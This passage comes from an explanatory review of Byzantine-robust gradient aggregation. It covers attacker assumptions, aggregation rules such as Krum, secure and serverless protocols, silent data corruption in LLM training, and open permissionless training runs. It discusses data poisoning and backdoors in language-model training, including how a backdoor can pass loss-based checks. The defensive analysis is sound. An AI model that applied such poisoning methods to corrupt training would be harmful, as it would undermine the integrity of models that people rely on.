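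Chen and colleagues released a newer library, TFLlib, which covers images, text and tables. They found that several attacks with consistently strong results in idealised tests became unstable under practical conditions or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. They also compared 14 federated learning platforms and listed a robust aggregation rule for only three: IBM's, Alibaba's and the academic simulator Flower.

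### How many attackers are realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* is the best-known challenge to the usual test conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the assumptions in five influential papers, including the Krum and Bulyan papers and *A Little Is Enough*, with what they considered practical for services that train models on users' devices.

| | Earlier papers | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
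| Total workers | 50–100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Workers used per round | all | a small fraction |
| Attackers who send any vector | 20–50% | at most 0.01% |
| Attackers who only change their data | 20–50% | at most 0.1% |

Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. To send arbitrary vectors, the attacker would also have to break each phone's protection, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone able to do this could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

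The limits of 0.01% and 0.1% come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of actual attackers. They also make more sense for large services than for small ones. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, but in a service with 10,000 users, 0.01% is a single phone. The cost argument also applies only to deliberate attacks. A faulty software update could corrupt the results of every phone of one model without an attacker buying any phones.

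The paper's main finding is that simple defences are enough within these limits. Norm bounding shortens every update longer than a threshold and then averages all the updates, which is centred clipping with the reference point fixed at zero. On all three datasets, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In a run of 5,000 rounds, 0.1% of workers sent false vectors, which is ten times the assumed limit. Accuracy fell by less than five points under norm bounding and did not fall under the other two. Even with 10% attackers on FEMNIST, norm bounding did better than the trimmed mean.

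When there was no attack and 1,000 workers held different CIFAR-10 data, norm bounding matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. A production server may combine 5,000 updates per round, and Krum would have to compare about 12.5 million pairs of them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and claim that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 50 workers in each of 500 rounds, or 25,000 selections in total. If 0.01% of workers are attackers, the server will pick one about 2.5 times per run on average, and only about 8% of runs will avoid attackers. The attackers multiply their vectors by a number like 10²⁰, and the researchers acknowledge that one such vector stops all further learning.

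The reported drops in accuracy are small because the paper uses the highest accuracy from any round, including rounds before the first attacker appears. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. For FEMNIST, the paper gives a drop of ten points in the introduction but about two in the results. An operator who kept old copies of the model could go back to one, but the final model would usually be useless. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one attacker can control an average, although the paper presents the experiment as contradicting such claims.

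The paper considers banks and hospitals separately. It argues that attackers are unlikely to control these institutions' training systems for long, because professionals maintain the software and contracts bind the participants. In its tests, false data from the institutions' users had no effect, even with plain averaging.

Chen and colleagues made a similar case in 2026, with two calculations about a server that picks ten of 100 workers per round. An attacker would need to control about 70 workers to have at least four of them picked in 99% of rounds. This is a fair objection to papers that assume a fixed share of attackers in every round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular worker five times in a row. If 20 of the 100 workers are attackers, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least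 one of them is about 61%.

### The case for keeping the worst case

*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) defends the Byzantine model even for the milder attacker whom critics consider realistic, one who can only corrupt training data. It concludes that the Byzantine model is "not an overkill" in this case because the best Byzantine-robust methods also give optimal protection against data poisoning. The result covers attacks that aim to reduce the trained model's overall performance, not backdoors.

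Peng and colleagues' results in favour of averaging probably concern a different attacker, which would explain the apparent conflict with this result. Their proof covers only wrong labels, and an attacker who can also change the images may be able to do more harm.

Bareilles and colleagues argue that secure aggregation matters beyond distributed training, because poisoned data produce a harmful gradient even when a model trains on a single machine. They also cite work on large language models in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples is enough for an attack to succeed. If that holds more widely, a tiny percentage of attackers is less reassuring, because in a large enough system it can still mean many attackers.

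González and colleagues justify reporting the worst attack by noting that aggregation rules often do well against the threats they were designed for and badly against others. In their example, the trimmed mean withstood the tuned version of *A Little Is Enough* but not the other two attacks.

The convention of testing with 20% attackers has persisted despite the criticism, partly because it makes papers comparable. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan and colleagues, uses it for that reason, even though Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who had criticized the convention, are co-authors. The paper does warn against testing only small groups of institutions and ignoring services with very many devices.

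### Three research communities

Some of the disagreement comes from different academic traditions. Krum came from researchers in distributed computing, where a method should work for any behaviour of up to f machines. *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer* (2023), from the Swiss university EPFL, judges methods by their breakdown point, their robustness and the number of gradients they need. None of these criteria depends on who the attackers are or what an attack would cost them.

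Researchers in statistics and optimisation study how fast the error falls and whether any method could do better. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), published at the machine learning conference ICML, has "optimal statistical rates" in its full title. Karimireddy and colleagues published centred clipping at ICML and bucketing at ICLR, and both papers pair a method with a lower bound. The experiments in these papers are small and mainly check that the predicted effects occur.

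Fang and colleagues published their optimised attacks at USENIX Security in 2020. The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2021, and *Back to the Drawing Board* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. These papers specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, then measure the loss of accuracy. *A Survey for Federated Learning Evaluations* (2023) found that papers at security conferences prioritise evaluating security and privacy, while theoretical analysis of either was still rare in federated learning research.

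The boundaries between research communities are loose. For example, *A Little Is Enough* appeared at NeurIPS rather than at a security conference. Security researchers also disagree about which assumptions are realistic. Fang and colleagues assumed that attackers control 20% of the workers in a paper at one leading security conference, and two years later *Back to the Drawing Board*, published at another, called such numbers impractical.

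## Running robust training at large scale

Most experiments on robust rules have used models with at most a few million parameters, while large language models have billions. At that size, an operator has to consider where the gradients go, who may see them, and whether a robust rule is the best protection.

### Every gradient in one place

For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, so a central server with a hundred workers receives 1.6 terabytes in every round. A server that averages can add each vector to a running total and discard it, but Krum and the medians need all hundred vectors at once.

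The arithmetic is less of a problem. Krum's pairwise comparisons take about 10¹⁴ operations here. Computing gradients on a million tokens (words or word fragments) takes about 400 times as many, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. But a hundred workers share the gradient work, while the server makes the comparisons alone. If the server is only as fast as one worker, the comparisons make each round about a quarter longer.

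Large runs usually avoid a central server. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* describes butterfly all-reduce, in which each machine collects one slice of the parameters from all the others, averages that slice and sends the result back. Each machine sends about two gradients' worth of data, however many machines take part.

Splitting gradients into slices, each combined by a different machine, suits coordinate-wise rules because they treat every parameter separately. Krum could work with slices too, because the squared distance between two gradients is the sum of the squared distances between their slices. So no single machine has to see every gradient in full. But each machine controls the result for its slice, as a central server would, which is acceptable only if those machines are trustworthy.

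In the largest runs, a "worker" is also a group of machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 graphics processors, dividing both the model and the data among them. One faulty chip can spoil the gradient of its whole group.

### What AggregaThor measured

Damaskinos and colleagues built Multi-Krum and Bulyan into Google's TensorFlow library in 2019. TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could bypass these rules and overwrite the model. The researchers patched the server to refuse such commands.

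The AggregaThor experiments used a network with 1.75 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with 19 workers, one trusted server and no attackers. Ordinary TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds. The table shows how much longer AggregaThor took with f = 4, and what share of the running time was spent on aggregation.

| Rule | Extra time to the same accuracy | Share of time spent aggregating |
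|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7% | not given |
| Multi-Krum | 19% | 27% |
| Bulyan | 43% | 52% |
| Coordinate-wise median | not given | 35% |

The median needs fewer operations than Multi-Krum in theory but took a larger share, probably because the researchers had put more work into optimising Multi-Krum. The overhead also depends on the model. Multi-Krum and Bulyan scaled better with ResNet-50, a larger network, because computing its gradients takes much longer than combining them. These results are weak evidence of how the rules would scale to hundreds of workers, where the n² in the cost starts to matter.

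A robust rule can save time on a network that loses packets. TensorFlow normally uses a protocol that resends lost packets and slows down when many are lost. Damaskinos and colleagues let up to eight of the 19 workers use a faster protocol that never resends packets, and treated the damaged gradients as Byzantine. With 10% of packets lost, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast as ordinary TensorFlow. Loss rates this high are unlikely inside a data centre but plausible over long distances.

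### When the server may not look

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most robust rules need to compare. RFA avoids this problem only by trusting the devices to compute their own weights.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes several other compromises. BREA computes the distances between updates cryptographically but reveals those distances to the server, which runs Multi-Krum. SHARE securely adds up the updates in random groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages, which the server can see. Sable computes a trimmed mean on encrypted data but relies on one powerful server to follow the protocol. EIFFeL checks that each hidden update meets some condition but does not use a formally robust rule.

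Giskard has no server. It finds the coordinate-wise median from participants' answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose five honest participants hold 0.7, 0.95, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.25, and two attackers always answer no. The median is the fourth-smallest of the seven values.

1. How many values are at most 0? None, so the median is higher.
2. At most 2? Five, so it is lower.
3. At most 1? Three, so it is higher.
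4. At most 1.5? Five, so it is lower.

The search continues until it converges to 1.1. The search needs only the number of yes answers, so the individual answers can stay secret. The protocol checks that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, so two attackers can change a count by at most two.

In Giskard, small random committees arranged in a tree add up the answers. The top committee adds random noise to each total before releasing it, so the result reveals little about any one participant. This gives better accuracy than having each participant add noise to their own update, which spreads out the honest updates and makes attackers harder to spot. In one test with reversed gradients, Giskard reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for a strong robust rule applied to already noisy updates.

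Giskard tolerates attackers as long as they make up less than a quarter of the participants. The abstract mentions experiments with up to a million participants, but those figures are estimates from a model, and the accuracy tests ran without the cryptography. With a million participants and 10% attackers, the busiest participant would handle an estimated 2 terabytes of traffic to compute the median of a single number, and traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A single large committee would be up to 722 times worse in Touat and colleagues' comparison, but neither design is close to practical for a neural network.

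Giskard also inherits the median's weakness when participants' data differ. With 100 participants, 25 of them attackers sending reversed gradients, its accuracy on MNIST was 97% when everyone had similar data and 18% when the data were very uneven.

### Training without a trusted server

If no server is trustworthy, the participants have to agree on the result among themselves. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) proved that this kind of learning is equivalent to averaging agreement, in which honest machines must end up with nearly the same vector, close to the average of their starting vectors. One of its two algorithms works with n ≥ 3f + 1, the same limit as in the Byzantine generals problem, while the other needs n ≥ 6f + 1 but gets closer to the honest average.

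ClippedGossip, from 2022, reduces traffic by having each machine exchange parameters only with its neighbours. But its robustness then depends on the shape of the network, because a few attackers who control the only links between two groups of machines can keep the groups from agreeing.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* objects that methods in which peers send one another full vectors at every step do not scale. With 64 peers and the 8-billion-parameter model, each peer would send about a terabyte per round, compared with about 32 gigabytes for butterfly all-reduce. Its own protocol keeps the slices and adds random checks:

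1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch. Every peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to that gradient.
2. The peers exchange slices, and each peer combines one slice with centred clipping.
3. The peers jointly draw random numbers that attackers can neither predict nor influence. These numbers pick a few validators and a target for each.
4. A validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of working on a new one. If the fingerprints differ, it accuses the target.
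5. Everyone else repeats the disputed computation and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

A further test catches peers who combine their slice incorrectly. With n peers, the checks together add about n² numbers to each peer's traffic (roughly 4,000 for 64 peers), regardless of model size.

Because of the bans, an attacker risks expulsion with every false gradient and can expect to cheat only a limited number of times. If training runs long enough, the proven convergence rate is therefore the same as without attackers, whereas with worker momentum alone, attackers slow training permanently.

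In the largest experiment, 64 machines trained the language model ALBERT-large, and 31 of them were Byzantine. With four validators per step, the protocol banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the model caught up with its normal progress after about 150 steps. The result is impressive, but it covers only two attacks, with one run each. Both attacks were crude. In one the attackers sent reversed gradients, and in the other they sent vectors pointing in a random direction. The researchers left out the two subtle attacks of 2019 because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication. The CIFAR-10 experiments included both, and *A Little Is Enough* was the only attack there that required two validators among 16 peers instead of one.

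A banned attacker may come back under a new name. The protocol therefore requires newcomers to compute gradients honestly for a while before their work counts, so that influence depends on computing power rather than the number of accounts. The paper offers this as a heuristic, without a convergence proof.

### Repeating the work or testing the result

Random checks work only if a validator has the same data as its target and gets exactly the same numbers. Validators can share public text, but not private messages. Matching the numbers exactly is hard because different processors may add them in a different order and round them differently. The 16 machines in the smaller ALBERT test all had the same graphics card, so that test did not show whether the checks work across different cards.

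*DRACO* (2018) has several workers compute every gradient so that the server can compare the copies. According to Damaskinos and colleagues, it needs fewer workers than Bulyan, but they have to compute 2f + 1 times as many gradients and agree on the order of the data. In the AggregaThor tests, DRACO was at least ten times slower than the TensorFlow systems. The developers of a competing system ran those tests, and DRACO used a different library, so the exact factor means little, but DRACO cannot avoid computing the extra gradients.

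Other methods give the server a small clean dataset. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019, estimates how much each update would lower the loss on the server's data, subtracts a penalty for large updates, and averages the best-scoring ones. FLTrust weights each update by how well its direction agrees with the server's own update. Neither method needs an honest majority, but the clean data must resemble the honest workers' data. A server with only English text would reject or down-weight honest updates from a phone used to write in Welsh, just as Krum would reject them.

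| Approach | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule | an honest majority with similar gradients | less accuracy, more work at the server |
| Redundant computation | workers can share data in an agreed order | 2f + 1 times the gradients |
| Trusted dataset | clean data that represent everyone | testing every update |
| Random checks | anyone can repeat a computation exactly | the validators' time |

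### Faulty chips in data centres

A company that trains a model on its own machines has all the data and can repeat any computation. Its main concern is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such corruption. In *Gemini* (2023), Google said it expected such corruption every week or two.

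Ma and colleagues trained the same models on healthy machines and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for such errors. They used software that fixed the order of every operation, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

Some values inside the network were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, but the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of its length. During pretraining, the loss looked the same as on a healthy machine, while the parameters slowly drifted away from the healthy machine's. Fine-tuning also mostly went well, but on one machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading comprehension task. The finished model got every test question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

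A robust rule would help little against most of these errors, because honest gradients computed on different batches often differ by far more than 5%, which would hide the error. The error is easier to detect when two machines process the same batch, since their results should agree to the last digit.

To find faulty hardware while training the first Gemini models, Google's engineers replayed computations exactly and ran scanners on idle and standby machines. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method, in which the system immediately repeats any step with suspicious metrics and compares checksums from each chip to locate the fault. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The system now finds a bad chip and excludes it from the run within a few minutes, where finding one could previously take many hours.

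This takes far less computation than running every step on three machines and having them vote on the result. But a corrupted step triggers no replay if the metrics still look normal, and Ma and colleagues found a lot of corruption that did not show up in the loss. They suggest keeping a spare copy of the model that repeats a different worker's batch at every step.

Google's Ironwood chip checks for defects by repeating randomly chosen operations when part of the processor would otherwise be idle, without waiting for suspicious metrics. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that this takes no extra time and has found defective chips that every other test had missed. The check covers the chip's vector unit, while a separate self-test covers the matrix unit, which does most of the arithmetic.

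Academic work in 2026 has also explored selective recomputation. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for potentially harmful parameter updates and redo the latest step when they find one, which worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that errors in the attention mechanism's computation of queries and keys had especially lasting effects. Repeating that computation and adding two lighter safeguards slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

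Xia and colleagues injected the faults artificially, and injected faults can easily differ from real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a graphics processor's circuits and found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. A test that flips only single bits may therefore be too easy to pass.

### Training with strangers' computers

Open training projects are closer to the setting Krum was designed for, since anyone with suitable hardware can join. Many projects have avoided untrusted participants by choosing who can join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) write in *Covenant-72B* that INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Psyche Consilience (40 billion) admitted only approved contributors.

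Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, was trained using Gauntlet, a system of scores and rewards that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) had introduced in a live run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Each participant trains for 30 steps on assigned data and uploads a compressed update. A validator then measures the loss on a small batch before and after applying the update, much as Zeno does. The validator tests only some participants in each round, so it also keeps a ranking over time.

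Another test targets freeloaders. If an update lowers the loss more on random data than on the participant's assigned data, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. The validator picks the best contributors, at most 20 per round. The system scales their updates relative to the median length, so that no one can dominate, and takes a plain average.

At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and the finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B on standard tests. No participant ruined the model, but its performance doesn't show whether anyone tried to. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the unused updates may have been poor or dishonest, and others were surplus. Taking part required at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, whose price must have discouraged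 casual attackers and made fake identities expensive.

A backdoor could pass a loss test, because ordinary text doesn't trigger it. Scaling would limit how much one participant could do in a round, but an attacker who kept earning good scores could push the model in the same direction for months. Lidin and colleagues report no test with planted attackers. Participants also have to trust the validator, which has much the same role as the server in the standard setting.

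Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days with 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. To prevent malicious behaviour, a program called the Authorizer checks the software of everyone who joins. This helps only if participants can't tamper with the software afterwards.

The model in that run was split into seven stages, and each batch passed through seven different machines, one per stage. A malicious machine could therefore send false intermediate results to honest ones, whose gradients would then be wrong as well. If 5% of the machines at every stage were malicious and the system chose one machine per stage at random, about 30% of batches would pass through at least one malicious machine. Theorems about robust rules are stated in terms of the number of malicious workers and assume that all other workers' gradients are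 sound, so they don't apply directly to this kind of training.

The Gemini and Covenant-72B reports don't describe using Krum, Bulyan, a coordinate-wise median or a trimmed mean to combine gradients, though companies don't publish everything about their training systems. A few federated learning platforms offer such rules, but this doesn't show that anyone has trained a large model with them.
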